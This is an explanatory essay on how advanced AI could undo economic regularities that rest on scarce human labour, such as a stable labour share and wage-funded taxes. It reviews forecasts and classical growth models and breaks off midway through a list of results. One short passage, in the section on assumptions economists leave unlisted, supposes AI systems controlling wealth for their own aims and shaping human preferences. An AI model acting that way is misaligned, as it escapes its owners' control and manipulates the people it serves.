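# Which economic regularities in AI forecasts depend on human labour being scarce

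## The regularities and what scarce labour means

Economists who forecast AI's effects mostly reason from the industrial economies of the past two centuries. In those economies, workers have received a fairly steady share of national income, wages have risen with output per hour, and earnings from work have paid for most household spending and much of government. These patterns are recent. *The Facts of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2015) records that average income in Western Europe and the United States only about doubled between the year 1 and 1820, then rose more than twentyfold by 2006.

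One explanation for the change is that human labour became scarce. Production needed it, and its supply grew slowly while machines and technical knowledge multiplied. Advanced AI could remove that condition. Some of the industrial patterns would then lose their basis and others might survive, so a forecaster has to know which is which. Five of them matter most:

1. The labour share, the fraction of an economy's income that goes to workers as wages and benefits, stays roughly stable.
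2. Real wages rise with productivity, meaning output per hour worked by humans.
3. Wages finance most consumer demand.
4. Output per person grows by about 2% a year, which the accumulation of capital alone could not sustain.
5. The tax base rests on labour income.

The stable labour share and the steady growth rate are the core of the Kaldor facts, long-run patterns that the economist Nicholas Kaldor described in 1957. A Federal Reserve summary of his list also includes a real wage that grows over time. John Maynard Keynes had already called the steadiness of labour's share surprising in 1939. Economists since David Ricardo had expected the share to move with the quantity and quality of the other inputs. *Estimating the US labor share* (2017), an article from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), charts the share's decline since the late twentieth century and notes that "some facts turn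 out to be temporary". *Growth and the Kaldor Facts* (2019) concludes, however, that constant trends still describe most of the data to a first approximation, though growth in output per worker has slowed in the United States and Britain since the 1970s.

US output per person rose from around $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014, in constant dollars, and Jones finds that growth averaged close to 2% a year across very different sub-periods. Saving and investment alone could not have produced this. If the number of workers and the technology stay the same, each additional machine adds less than the one before, until new investment only replaces what wears out. Jones's accounts for US private business fit that reasoning. Output per hour grew 2.5% a year between 1948 and 2013, of which technology contributed 2.0 percentage points, changes in the workforce such as more schooling 0.3, and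 a rising ratio of capital to output only 0.1. The method credits technology with the investment that better technology makes worthwhile, so the 0.1 does not mean that machines were unimportant. In a later essay, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones thinks it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will push growth above its old rate, with a delay while people remain the weak links in production.

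The regularities in consumer demand and tax revenue depend on who receives income. Korinek (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, writes that one of labour's vital functions in a modern economy is to be most people's main source of income. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, write that advanced economies raise revenue chiefly from labour income, with consumption taxes in support. The US Congressional Budget Office, in *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026), projects federal revenue of $5,596 billion for 2026. Individual income taxes supply $2,751 billion of that and payroll taxes $1,826 billion, together 82%. This share overstates how much revenue comes from work, because individual income taxes also fall on dividends, interest and capital gains. Payroll taxes alone supply about a third of federal revenue.

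### The wage identity

The first two regularities on the list are nearly one fact. The labour share is total pay divided by total output. Total pay is the average hourly wage times the hours worked, so rearranging the definition gives

w = λ × (Y/L)

where w is the real wage, λ the labour share, Y output and L hours of human work. If λ stays constant, wages must rise in exact proportion to productivity. If λ falls, wages lag behind.

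Suppose an hour of work yields $100 of output and the labour share is 60%, so average pay is $60 an hour. If productivity rises by 50%, to $150 an hour, while the labour share falls to 45%, average pay rises by only 12.5%, to $67.50. It would have risen to $90 if the share had stayed at 60%, and would have remained at $60 if the share had fallen to 40%.

The identity describes average pay, which combines a chief executive's pay with a cleaner's. It holds exactly only if the same price index deflates both wages and output, but official statistics use two different indices. BLS reports that in roughly the fifteen years after 2000, US productivity growth exceeded growth in real hourly compensation by 1.1 percentage points. The falling labour share accounted for 0.6 points of the gap, and the difference between the price indices accounted for the other 0.5.

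The identity also doesn't imply that a falling share is bad for wages, since whatever lowers λ may raise Y/L by more. Autor and Kausik (2026) argue in *Resolving the automation paradox* that this is what usually happens. They estimate that the decline in the US labour share accounted for about 16% of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. The direction of the argument is sound, but the estimate is unreliable because it depends on the units used for capital. Their calculation varies the labour share while holding the technology level fixed, and the resulting formula contains the logarithm of capital per hour of work, so measuring capital in thousands of dollars instead of dollars changes the result. They also assume competitive markets, and note that where firms lower the labour share by using market power, wages should fall with no offsetting gain.

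### Marginal products and substitution

In the standard account, the wage in a competitive market equals the marginal product of labour, the extra output from one more worker or hour. Suppose ten pickers in an orchard bring in 1,000 kilograms a day and an eleventh raises that to 1,060. The marginal product is 60 kilograms, although the average output per picker is 96. The owner will not pay the eleventh picker more than 60, and if the pickers are interchangeable, none of them can get more. Together they receive 660 kilograms, or 62% of the harvest. The other 400 go to the owner as rent, the income from an input whose quantity is fixed. The wage would fall if there were more pickers and rise if there were more trees.

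The effect of a new machine depends on how readily producers swap one input for another as relative prices change, which economists measure as the elasticity of substitution. With an elasticity of 2, firms use roughly 20% more machines per worker when machines become 10% cheaper relative to labour. Spending on machines then rises relative to the wage bill, so the labour share falls. With an elasticity of 0.5, firms use only about 5% more machines per worker, and the labour share rises. With an elasticity of exactly one, known as the Cobb-Douglas case, the increase in machines per worker offsets their lower price and the labour share stays constant. Inputs are called gross substitutes when the elasticity is above one and gross complements when it is below one. The review *AI and jobs* (2025) gives self-checkout machines and cashiers as an example of high substitutability, and autopilot systems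 and pilots as an example of complements.

Autor and Kausik report that published estimates of the elasticity of substitution between aggregate capital and labour range from about 0.5 to 1.5, and their own figure for the United States is 0.92. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, interpret the evidence as putting today's elasticity at or below one. On that interpretation, labour still limits production, and the central question about AI is whether it raises the elasticity above one.

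Even then, wages need not fall. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI lowers the labour share when the elasticity between AI and labour exceeds one, but it lowers the wage only when the elasticity exceeds a second, higher threshold. Output per worker rises in either case. Between the two thresholds, workers earn more but receive a smaller share of the total, as in the $67.50 example.

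Inputs also differ in how their supply responds to price. Firms make more of a reproducible input when it is profitable to do so, while the supply of a fixed input barely changes. An advanced AI chip cost around $60,000 in 2024, partly because few factories could make one, but it is reproducible because high prices lead firms to build more factories. Land in central London is fixed, however high its price. Economists call anything with a positive price scarce, which would include even very cheap labour. A narrower definition is more useful here, in which labour is scarce when production needs it and its supply grows more slowly than that of the other inputs.

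### Korinek's three eras

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) summarises economic history and one possible future in three production functions. In each, Y is output, A is the technology level and F is the rule that turns inputs into output. T stands for land, L for human labour, K for capital such as buildings and equipment, and M for machine labour, meaning AI systems and robots that do work people would otherwise do.

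| Era | Production function | What multiplies | What is scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malthusian | Y = A F(T, L) | People | Land |
| Industrial | Y = A F(K, L) | Capital | Human labour |
| AGI | Y = A F(K, L + M) | Capital and machine labour | No input in the formula; perhaps land, energy or raw materials outside it |

In the Malthusian era, people were the reproducible input. Higher incomes led to larger families, but the amount of land was fixed, so the marginal product of labour fell back to subsistence. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) similarly treats labour as an input that societies accumulated out of rising output for most of the past 10,000 years. The link between income and population growth ended with the demographic transition, when richer families began to have fewer children.

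Labour grew during the industrial era, but much more slowly than output and capital. In Jones's figures for Western Europe and the United States, population rose fivefold between 1820 and 2006 while total output rose about a hundredfold. US capital has roughly kept pace with output, at least since 1948. Labour became the bottleneck, and Korinek attributes today's level of wages to this.

The third formula describes artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all the cognitive work people do. Korinek also assumes that robots can do the physical work. The plus sign in the formula means that an hour of machine labour can perfectly replace an hour of human labour, so the two earn the same and human labour loses its special position.

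These are deliberate simplifications. Land still mattered to production after 1800, though Trammell and Korinek put the share of natural resources in today's income below 5%. The plus sign, which treats human and artificial labour as perfect substitutes, is more contestable. Korinek himself lists activities in which buyers may still want a person, including childcare, therapy, sport and religious services, and he expects many other jobs to persist for a while because of regulation or slow adoption. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) treats human and artificial labour as imperfect substitutes. In its model, a growing stock of artificial labour can raise or lower workers' income, depending on how easily one kind of labour can replace the other.

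### More people, or machines that replace people

Labour can therefore stop being scarce in two ways. The population can grow, as in the Malthusian era, which makes labour abundant but still necessary. Or machines can take over the work, which makes labour replaceable, so production can expand without it.

A small calculation shows the difference between the two. The economy in it has fixed land, and all labour, human or machine, receives 60% of output (the Cobb-Douglas case). In one version the number of workers doubles, and in the other it stays the same but machines are added that do exactly as much work as the extra people would have done.

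| Change from the starting point | Twice as many people | Same people plus machines |
|---|---|---|
| Output | +52% | +52% |
| Wage per hour | −24% | −24% |
| Output per human hour | −24% | +52% |
| Human labour share | 60%, unchanged | 60% to 30% |
| Total wages | +52% | −24% |

The wage falls equally in both versions, because the same amount of work goes into the land and an employer pays no more for a person's hour than for an identical hour from a machine. With more people, total wages still rise in step with output, and so does any spending or tax revenue that depends on them. With machines, productivity rises by half but total wages fall by a quarter, and the machines' owners collect 30% of the larger output, as much as all the workers together.

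Wages fall here because land is fixed. Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants with the same skills as the existing population. In either case, if all other inputs can expand too, wages return to their old level once there is enough capital to equip the larger workforce. But the human labour share does not recover in the robot case, because the robots' earnings go to their owners.

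Ownership also changes how the supply of extra labour grows. Edhan and Hellman describe artificial labour as acting like labour in production but accumulating like capital. People take well over a decade to become workers, and in a Malthusian economy their numbers shrink when wages drop below subsistence, which pushes wages up again. The stock of machines grows for as long as investing in them pays, and the income they earn can finance more of them. This growth doesn't depend on whether human wages cover food and rent, so there is no counterpart to the Malthusian floor under wages.

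Past plagues and waves of migration changed L in Korinek's formulas but left M at zero. We can therefore use wage and rent records from these episodes to estimate how strongly pay responds to the number of workers. The records are much weaker evidence about the labour share, consumer demand or tax revenue under AGI, because in every episode the work still required people, who were paid for it.

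## Forecasts that take the regularities as given

Most forecasters start with the current economy, estimate how much cheaper AI will make some of its work, and leave everything else on its existing path. Four American forecasts use this method over horizons of ten to fifty years. They come from the economist Daron Acemoglu, the bank Goldman Sachs, the Penn Wharton Budget Model (a research group at the University of Pennsylvania) and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO). Each uses an equation or input that extends an industrial regularity into the future.

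### Acemoglu's sum of task savings

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, divides production into tasks and applies Hulten's theorem, a result from growth accounting. When an activity becomes slightly cheaper, the technology level of the whole economy rises by that activity's share of GDP times the proportional fall in its cost. If road haulage made up 3% of GDP and its cost fell by 10%, the gain would be 0.3%. *AI Economics* (2026) writes the version for AI as a product of four terms:

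gain in technology level ≈ task scope × feasibility × labour share × saving per task

Task scope is the share of the wage bill that pays for tasks AI could do. Feasibility is the fraction of those tasks where using AI would be worth the expense. The saving per task covers labour cost only, so the formula multiplies it by the labour share to get the saving in total cost.

Acemoglu puts the scope at about 20% and the feasible fraction at 23%, so AI affects about 4.6% of the economy within ten years. Labour costs in those tasks fall by about 27%. Labour makes up somewhat more than half of their total cost, so total cost falls by about 15%. Multiplying 4.6% by 15% gives a rise in the technology level of roughly 0.7% over the decade. Acemoglu then lowers the figure to about 0.55%, because most experiments with AI tools have covered easy, well-defined tasks. He kept to that number in an interview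 with Lichtenberg (2026), *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, and put the effect on GDP at 1% to 1.5%. GDP rises by more than the technology level because better technology makes additional investment worthwhile.

Acemoglu uses today's labour share as a weight in calculating his headline number, and his formula does not predict how that share will change. Lowering the share from 60% to 50% cuts the forecast gain by a sixth, although an AI capable of lowering it that far would probably bring a much larger gain. Acemoglu does not claim that the share will stay constant, and elsewhere in the paper he predicts that AI will widen the gap between capital and labour income.

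Multiplying a task's share of GDP by its cost saving gives a reasonable estimate of the gain in GDP when the saving is small. If a task makes up 5% of GDP and its cost falls by 15%, this formula gives a gain of 0.75%. An exact calculation for a simple economy gives 0.79% if the elasticity of substitution between this task and the others is 0.5, and 0.88% if it is 2. If the cost falls by 90%, the formula gives 4.5%, but the exact gain is 7% with the lower elasticity and 45% with the higher one. With the higher elasticity, buyers shift so heavily towards the cheap task that its share of spending rises from 5% to about a third. Today's shares are therefore a poor guide when costs change this much.

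The size of the forecast depends more on the inputs about tasks than on the labour share. *AI Economics* reports that the same formula gives a productivity gain of 1.8 percentage points a year, before adjustments, when the inputs come from the AI company Anthropic's data on how people use its models. Acemoglu's estimate works out at less than 0.06 points a year for the technology level, or 0.10 to 0.15 for GDP. No plausible difference in the labour share could explain a gap that wide.

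Acemoglu explicitly limits his forecast to AI that is not close to AGI. He told Lichtenberg that for really large gains from automation "we really, really need something close to AGI". He doubts that AGI is near because current models fail too often at complex professional work. His ten-year number therefore depends on a judgement about what AI will be able to do, which the accounting cannot test.

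### Adoption curves and re-employed workers

*The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025) extends Acemoglu's method to 2075 for the Penn Wharton Budget Model. Arnon finds that 40% of labour income is exposed to AI, twice Acemoglu's figure, mainly because he includes tasks that AI could do only in part (between 50% and 90%), which Acemoglu leaves out. He assumes that the exposed share of GDP equals the exposed share of labour income, and that firms will eventually automate 23% of it. The affected part of the economy grows from just under 10% of GDP to about 15% over two decades, while the saving in labour costs rises from 25% to 40%. With a labour share of 60%, the later values give 0.15 × 0.40 × 0.60, or 3.6%, close to Arnon's published estimate of 3.7% for 2075.

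He also adds a term for the speed of adoption, which he bases on the spread of personal computers, the internet, smartphones and cloud computing. These technologies typically reached 40% to 50% of workers in their first decade. On this curve, AI adds 0.01 percentage points to annual growth in the technology level in 2025 and 0.2 points at the peak in 2032. The boost falls to about 0.1 points by the end of the 2030s and eventually to less than 0.04. It persists at that level only because the industries most exposed to AI were already growing faster and by then make up more of the economy.

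The adoption curve therefore takes steady growth as given. Underlying growth continues at its old trend, AI reduces costs once, and the extra growth fades after firms have finished adopting AI. Arnon lists AI's possible effect on innovation among the model's omissions. This is a large omission over fifty years, because AI that speeds up research could keep raising growth after every firm has adopted today's tools.

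Some of the inputs are also dated. The 23% comes from Svanberg and colleagues' work on computer vision, the automated interpretation of images. Several of the studies behind the 25% saving tested ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4 or early coding assistants, which are generations behind the tools of late 2026. Arnon asks for considerable caution. He also tests a wider definition of exposure that covers 48% of GDP, but this raises the 2075 gain only to 4.4% because the other terms stay the same.

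Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs made a much higher forecast in *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (2023). They estimated that generative AI could raise US productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years after adoption becomes widespread, and eventually raise world GDP by 7%. In their baseline, AI fully displaces about 7% of US workers, most of whom find new jobs that are only slightly less productive. Most other workers keep their jobs and get more done.

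Goldman's forecast takes a regularity as given when it assumes that displaced workers will find new jobs. If they find similar work, total hours hardly change, output rises and most households still live on wages. Briggs and Kodnani support the assumption by noting that about 60% of US workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940. This record of job creation is good evidence about machines that take over particular tasks, but weaker evidence about AI that can learn a new occupation as soon as one appears.

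### Taxable pay in the federal budget

In CBO's projection of the tax base, wages and salaries equal 42.3% of US GDP in 2025, 42.0% in 2026 and an average of 42.1% from 2031 to 2036. This measure is narrower than the labour share because it excludes benefits and the earnings of the self-employed. Payroll taxes stay at 5.7% of GDP throughout, and individual income taxes rise from 8.6% to 9.1%. Domestic corporate profits fall from 11.3% of GDP to 10.0%, whereas large-scale automation would suggest a rise.

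CBO (2026) projects that wider use of generative AI will speed up productivity growth, while the ageing population holds back the supply of labour. World Commerce Review's *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy* puts the AI effect at 0.1 percentage points a year on the technology level over the coming decade. CBO has published no figure for later years, although its debt projection runs to 2056, when federal debt reaches 175% of GDP. So in the official outlook, people are still the slow-growing input and AI makes them slightly more productive.

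Faster growth would help the budget considerably. World Commerce Review reports that an extra 0.5 percentage points of annual productivity growth would leave the debt 39 percentage points of GDP lower after three decades. In the model used in the Brookings working paper *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US*, GDP growth affects projected deficits far more than any other variable. But a forecast also needs to account for who earns the extra income, because payroll taxes fall on pay, not profits.

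CBO projects that wages and salaries will be 42.1% of GDP in 2036. If they were 37.1% instead, with GDP unchanged and payroll taxes falling in proportion, those taxes would raise roughly $2,350 billion rather than $2,666 billion. The loss of about $320 billion equals a tenth of that year's projected deficit, before any additional tax on the profits that replaced the pay. A flat share for pay is a sensible assumption for budgeting over the next few years, because the share usually moves slowly, but assuming it through 2036 amounts to forecasting that AI will not replace much labour.

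| Forecast | What it takes as given | What it derives | Where the assumption is defensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Today's task and labour shares; modest savings per task | Technology level up about 0.55% in ten years | Up to ten years, if AI stays well short of AGI |
| Goldman Sachs | Most displaced workers find similar jobs | Productivity growth up about 1.5 points a year for ten years | While new occupations still need people |
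| Arnon | Past adoption curves; an unchanged growth trend | Technology level up 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075 | To the mid-2030s, if AI remains a tool for some tasks |
| CBO | Pay near 42% of GDP to 2036; a small AI effect | Payroll taxes at 5.7% of GDP; debt at 120% of GDP in 2036 | The next few budgets |

### The case for extrapolating

Forecasters have good reasons to stay close to the historical pattern. Tabarrok (2025) points out in *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* that machines now do almost all the tasks that people did in 1800, yet workers still receive 50% to 60% of output. Because that share held steady, two centuries of rising productivity also raised wages. Tabarrok attributes the apparent decline in labour's share since the 1990s to a failure to count benefits such as employer healthcare, but the BLS series counts benefits and still declines.

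He attributes the stability to several effects of automation that restore the demand for labour. Cheaper products leave people with more to spend. When farming mechanised, households used the savings to buy textiles and cars, and those industries hired more workers. Better machines also attract investment, which gives each worker more equipment. Some innovations only replace older machines, as tractors replaced horse-drawn ploughs, and these raise incomes without displacing anyone from a task. Automation also creates work in building and supervising the machines, and idle workers give inventors a reason to find new uses for labour.

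The second of these effects shows that Tabarrok's whole argument depends on labour being scarce. He writes that workers collect the gains from automation because the supply of capital expands readily and the supply of labour does not. If machine labour can expand as readily as other capital, the extra spending on textiles and cars can also go to machines, and machines can take the supervisory jobs. The history supports his conclusion for as long as some necessary work remains that only people can do.

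Tabarrok replies that people would keep a comparative advantage in something, even against machines that are better at everything. He notes that over three centuries, population growth and global trade brought vast numbers of more capable people into competition with the least skilled workers, yet the incomes of the least skilled rose. A skilled worker would have to give up a better-paid job to work on an assembly line, which leaves that work for somebody else, and AGI systems would face constraints too.

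The logic is correct, but it guarantees work without guaranteeing a particular wage. Suppose a machine can draft 100 contracts or cook 20 meals in an hour, and a person can draft one contract or cook two meals. The person should cook, because the machine is 100 times as fast at drafting contracts but only ten times as fast at cooking. But the machine can cook two meals in six minutes, so nobody will pay the person more for them than the price of six minutes of machine time. If machine time is scarce and costs $200 an hour, the person can earn up to $20 an hour. If manufacturers can keep adding machines until an hour costs $1, the person can earn at most ten cents. The low-skilled workers in Tabarrok's example never faced this problem, because nobody could manufacture more skilled workers on demand.

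Other papers use taxes or growth to argue for extrapolation. ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor’s Share of Income* (2026) argues that the tax base would erode only if the labour share fell dramatically and stayed low for many years, and that this is unlikely because displaced workers usually find other work. FAI's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026) looks at the inventor Ray Kurzweil's failed 2001 prediction that information technology would let the US economy grow by more than 3.5% a year. From 2002 to 2024, growth exceeded that rate only in 2004, during the housing boom, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic.

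This is a fair warning against inferring economic growth from faster computers. But people still did most of the work during those years, so the episode could not show what happens when computers replace them. FAI also proposes a test. A simple statistical model of quarterly growth since late 2020 implies that one quarter of growth at an annual rate of 10% would be strong evidence against the old trend, while a quarter at 5% would not. Because the model uses about twenty quarters of data, including part of the pandemic rebound, growth could run at double its usual pace without the test showing a break from the trend.

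### Assumptions that nobody lists

Economists who do model AGI can still carry over assumptions from the industrial economy. They often change one or two parameters, such as the elasticity of substitution between machines and labour, and keep the rest of the standard model. Some of the assumptions they keep are so familiar that they never list them. For example, they assume that consumers are people with fairly settled preferences, that courts protect property, and that people own capital, whereas workers own themselves and can do only one job at a time.

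Each of these regularities could fail. AI systems might control wealth and spend it on their own aims, so demand could grow without human consumption growing. Systems much more capable than people might shape what people want, which would make consumers' choices a weaker guide to their welfare. Owners of capital can live on dividends only while some government can and will enforce their claims. Software that can copy itself does not have to give up one job to take another, so it does not face the trade-off that comparative advantage depends on.

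Taking the regularities as given matters more for some forecasts than for others. Acemoglu's ten-year estimate hardly needs a theory of AI consumers. A prediction that the labour share will fall doesn't need one either, since machines can displace paid work whoever does the spending. Taking the regularities as given is much riskier when predicting that people will live comfortably from owning shares, because that requires secure property and owners who stay in control. A conclusion can also be doubtful even when each assumption behind it is plausible. If it requires five assumptions, each with an independent 80% chance of being right, the chance that all five hold is 33%.

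### When labour can be manufactured

Byrnes (2025), in *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*, finds a conflict between two principles economists trust. One is that labour keeps its value as its supply grows. A larger population may lower wages temporarily, but people find new productive work, and dense cities are richer than empty countryside. The other is that manufactured products get cheaper as output grows, because producers build more factories and learn from experience.

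Byrnes then asks what will happen to the price of AGI, meaning the chips, electricity and robots that together can do what an ambitious adult can. If AGI counts as labour, its price should stay high because there will always be more for it to do, and people should be able to keep well-paid work alongside it. If it counts as a product, its price should fall towards the cost of making it, and human wages should fall too. He guesses that running such a system would cost well under $0.10 an hour, but this is very uncertain because it depends on an estimate of how much computation a human brain performs.

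Byrnes argues that the price of AGI depends on whether supply or demand grows faster. Manufacturers profit from making more AGI while it is expensive, and entrepreneurs, some of them AGI systems, profit from finding new uses for it while it is cheap. He concludes that anyone who accepts both principles should expect the world economy to grow by far more than 100% a year, which contradicts a third piece of conventional wisdom, that economies do not grow that fast.

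The first two principles do conflict, which explains why both sides of the wage debate can cite history. The evidence for the first comes from people, whose numbers no manufacturer can increase, and the evidence for the second comes from products that could not do a person's whole job, so neither covers a product that can. The inference to growth above 100% a year is weaker, because the two principles do not determine how fast chip factories and power stations can multiply. The first principle may also hold less widely than it seems to, since additional people pushed wages back towards subsistence in the Malthusian economy.

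In a comment on the essay, one reader objects that a price is high or low only relative to other prices. Human labour could lose most of its value measured in computing power, but if manufactured goods lost even more, a worker's wage would buy more of them than it does now. That could well happen with clothes, appliances and software. It is less certain for food and housing, because both need land, and machine owners competing for land could raise its price while wages fell.

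## Why the scarce input collects the gains in growth theory

Standard growth models differ in which inputs can multiply, and this determines who gains from better technology. Wages rise in models where machines multiply but the number of people is fixed. In models where people multiply but land is fixed, rents rise instead and wages return to their starting level.

*A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (Solow, 1956) includes an extreme case in which every machine needs a fixed number of workers. Suppose each machine needs one worker, and there are 100 machines and 90 workers. Ten machines stand idle, their owners compete for workers, and all the output goes to wages. If there are 110 workers instead, ten are idle, the wage falls to zero and the machine owners receive all the output. When producers can vary the mix of inputs, the outcome is less abrupt, but it still favours whichever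 input is harder to expand.

### Fixed land and a growing population

The Malthusian model assumes that the amount of land is fixed, that each additional worker on that land adds less output than the one before, and that population grows when incomes are high and shrinks when they are low.

*The Logic of the Malthusian Economy* explains the second assumption with a farm of fifty acres. A farmer working alone does best grazing cattle or sheep. Two people can keep milk cows, more can grow grain, and still more can tend vegetables and hoe weeds by hand. Each added person raises output, but by less than the one before. Around 1800 an acre could support a family in coastal China, while England had nearly twenty acres for each farm worker.

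The third assumption fixes the income at which population stops changing. *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) assumes that adults spend a constant fraction of their income on raising children. Each child in the model has a single parent, so the population replaces itself when each adult raises one child. If the fraction is a fifth and raising a child takes 100 kg of grain, this happens at an income of 500 kg. An adult with 600 kg raises 1.2 children, so the next generation is larger. The long-run income of 500 kg depends only on the fraction spent on children and the grain needed to raise each one, not on the technology level or the amount of land.

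CORE Econ's *Explaining the flat part of the hockey stick* describes how an invention affects such an economy. At first, 1,500 farmers produce 500 kg each. A better plough raises this to 600 kg, but the population then grows and each farmer has less land. The population stops growing at 2,100 farmers, when each again produces 500 kg.

This income is called subsistence, but it can be well above what people need to stay alive. *The Logic of the Malthusian Economy* counts both 1400 and 1650 as periods of stable population in England. An unskilled farm labourer's daily wage bought about eighteen pounds of wheat in 1400 and nine in 1650, while two pounds a day would have kept him fit for work. Customs that limited births, or diseases that raised deaths, made labour scarcer and so kept the subsistence wage higher.

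The farmers in these examples keep the whole harvest. To see what happens when landlords take part of it, let output be

Y = A × T^0.4 × L^0.6

where A is the technology level, T land and L labour. In a competitive market, workers receive 60% of output and landlords 40%. The wage is therefore 0.6 × Y/L, or

w = 0.6 × A × (T/L)^0.4

If w* is the subsistence wage, population settles where w = w*, which gives

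L = T × (0.6 × A/w*)^2.5

Doubling A multiplies the long-run population by 2^2.5, or about 5.7. Here is the adjustment in an economy that starts with 100 people and 100 units of output:

| | Before | Just after A doubles | After population adjusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 100 | 100 | 566 |
| Output | 100 | 200 | 566 |
| Wage | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| Total wages | 60 | 120 | 339 |
| Total rent | 40 | 80 | 226 |
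| Labour share | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The wage doubles and then falls back to its original level. Total wages and total rent grow by the same factor, but 5.7 times as many people share the wages, while the amount of land stays the same. A family that owned one acre throughout would end up collecting 5.7 times as much rent.

The labour share stays at 60% throughout, even though labour is the abundant input, because the elasticity of substitution between land and labour is one (the Cobb-Douglas case). A labour share can therefore be stable even when labour is not scarce.

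Wages also keep their usual relation to productivity, since they always equal 60% of output per worker. But better technology no longer raises output per worker or wages for long, because it raises the number of workers instead. A forecaster who checked only whether pay had kept up with productivity would miss this change.

Both results depend on the elasticity being one. If it were 0.5, with the same starting point, doubling A would roughly double the population and raise output 2.9-fold. Output per worker would rise 41% while the wage stayed the same, so the labour share would fall from 60% to 42%. Abundant labour can therefore lower the labour share even when machines replace no workers.

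Population also has to grow fast enough to keep better technology from raising wages. In the worked example, if technology improves by 0.1% a year, the wage stays constant when population grows by 0.25% a year, which people can manage. If technology improved by 2% a year, population would have to grow by 5% a year. The highest birth rates on record are 50 to 60 per thousand people, so population could grow that fast only if very few people died. Malthus and his contemporary David Ricardo assumed that inventions arrived rarely and by accident, and the model works only if something close to that is true.

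### Fixed labour and growing capital

Now let capital take the place of land:

Y = A × K^0.4 × L^0.6

The number of workers is fixed, and people can build more machines, K, by saving part of what they produce. Solow's model has a steadily growing workforce, but a constant one makes the argument easier to follow. He also assumes "no scarce nonaugmentable resource like land", and acknowledges that including one would make the model more like Ricardo's.

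Suppose an economy has 100 workers, 400 machines and output of 100. It saves 20% of output, and 5% of the machines wear out each year. Saving pays for 20 new machines a year, just enough to replace those that wear out. If the economy were given another 400 machines, output would rise only to 132, because of diminishing returns. Saving would then pay for 26 new machines a year while 40 wore out, so the stock would shrink back towards 400.

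Saving more raises growth only for a time. If the saving rate rose from 20% to 30%, output would climb to 131 and then stop growing. *Economic Growth and Capital Accumulation* (1956) presents a very similar model. In its example, doubling the saving rate from 5% to 10% raises annual growth by at most 0.4 percentage points, and the increase fades as capital accumulates.

Better technology has a much larger effect. Doubling A immediately raises output to 200. Saving then exceeds wear, so the stock of machines grows until it reaches 1,270, with output at 317. The number of workers has not changed, and the wage rises by the same factor as output, about 3.2. Here is the result next to the Malthusian one:

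| Long-run effect of doubling A | Land fixed, people multiply | People fixed, machines multiply |
|---|---|---|
| Output | × 5.7 | × 3.2 |
| Wage | Unchanged | × 3.2 |
| Rent per acre | × 5.7 | No land in the model |
| Income per machine | No machines in the model | Unchanged |
| Labour share | 60%, unchanged | 60%, unchanged |

The two economies have the same labour share and the same type of production function, yet workers gain nothing from the invention in one and more than triple their pay in the other. When each unit of the reproducible input earns more, more of that input enters production, until income per unit falls back to its old level. The fixed input cannot expand, so its owners keep the gain. In an industrial economy, the fixed input is working time, and nearly everybody owns some.

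Labour has to be slow to expand for investment to raise pay much. *Economic Growth and Capital Accumulation* points out that extra workers at a roughly constant wage can come from high birth rates, but also from underemployed people who live with relatives and from migrants who will come if the standard of living is good enough. While such a reserve lasts, investment mostly adds jobs rather than raising pay.

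The example uses the Cobb-Douglas case, in which the labour share cannot change. For other elasticities, a theorem credited to the economist Hirofumi Uzawa establishes what kind of technology a constant share requires. Jones and Scrimgeour (2004) prove it in *The Steady-State Growth Theorem*. The theorem assumes that output per worker grows at a steady rate, that capital and labour each receive a constant positive share of output, and that doubling both inputs doubles output. Technology must then be labour-augmenting along that path, meaning that it has the same effect as multiplying the hours people work. If output per worker grows by 2% a year, the effectiveness of an hour must also grow by 2% a year.

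Capital's share of income equals the return on capital times the ratio of capital to output. On a steady path, the share and the ratio are both constant, so the return is constant too. But capital per worker keeps growing, which would normally lower the return. The return stays constant only if effective labour grows as fast as capital.

With an elasticity of 0.5, for instance, an invention that doubles the effective labour in every hour of work raises the wage by only 2% at first. Machines become scarce relative to effective labour, so the return on them doubles and the labour share drops from 60% to 43%. The high return attracts investment. Once the number of machines has doubled, their return and the labour share are back to their original levels and the wage has doubled. Workers therefore get nearly all their gain from the investment that follows the invention. A period of flat wages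 and a falling labour share can be an early stage of ordinary growth, provided that labour remains the input that investment cannot supply.

Uzawa's theorem shows that technology must be labour-augmenting if growth is steady and factor shares are constant, but it does not predict that technology will take this form. Jones and Scrimgeour call the theorem very restrictive, and they exclude economies in which labour's share is zero.

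Solow's own article contains an exception to the rule that capital accumulation cannot sustain growth. In one of his examples, the elasticity of substitution is 2 and production is possible without labour. If people save enough, capital and output per worker then grow without limit, even if technology never improves. In a simple version, raising the number of machines per worker from one to nine doubles the wage from 2 to 4, while output per worker rises from 4 to 16. The labour share falls from 50% to 25%, and it approaches zero as machines per worker keep increasing. Diminishing returns to capital therefore limit growth only as long as machines need people to work with them.

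### When new technology must raise wages

Solow and Uzawa assume particular kinds of technological progress. Caselli and Manning (2017), in *Robot Arithmetic*, ask what can be said about any new technology that lets an economy produce more from the same inputs. They compare economies that have fully adjusted to different levels of technology, and assume constant returns to scale, competitive markets and a constant interest rate. They reach three results:

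1. The average real wage rises, provided that investment goods such as machines do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods.
2. At least one type of worker gains, even if that condition fails.
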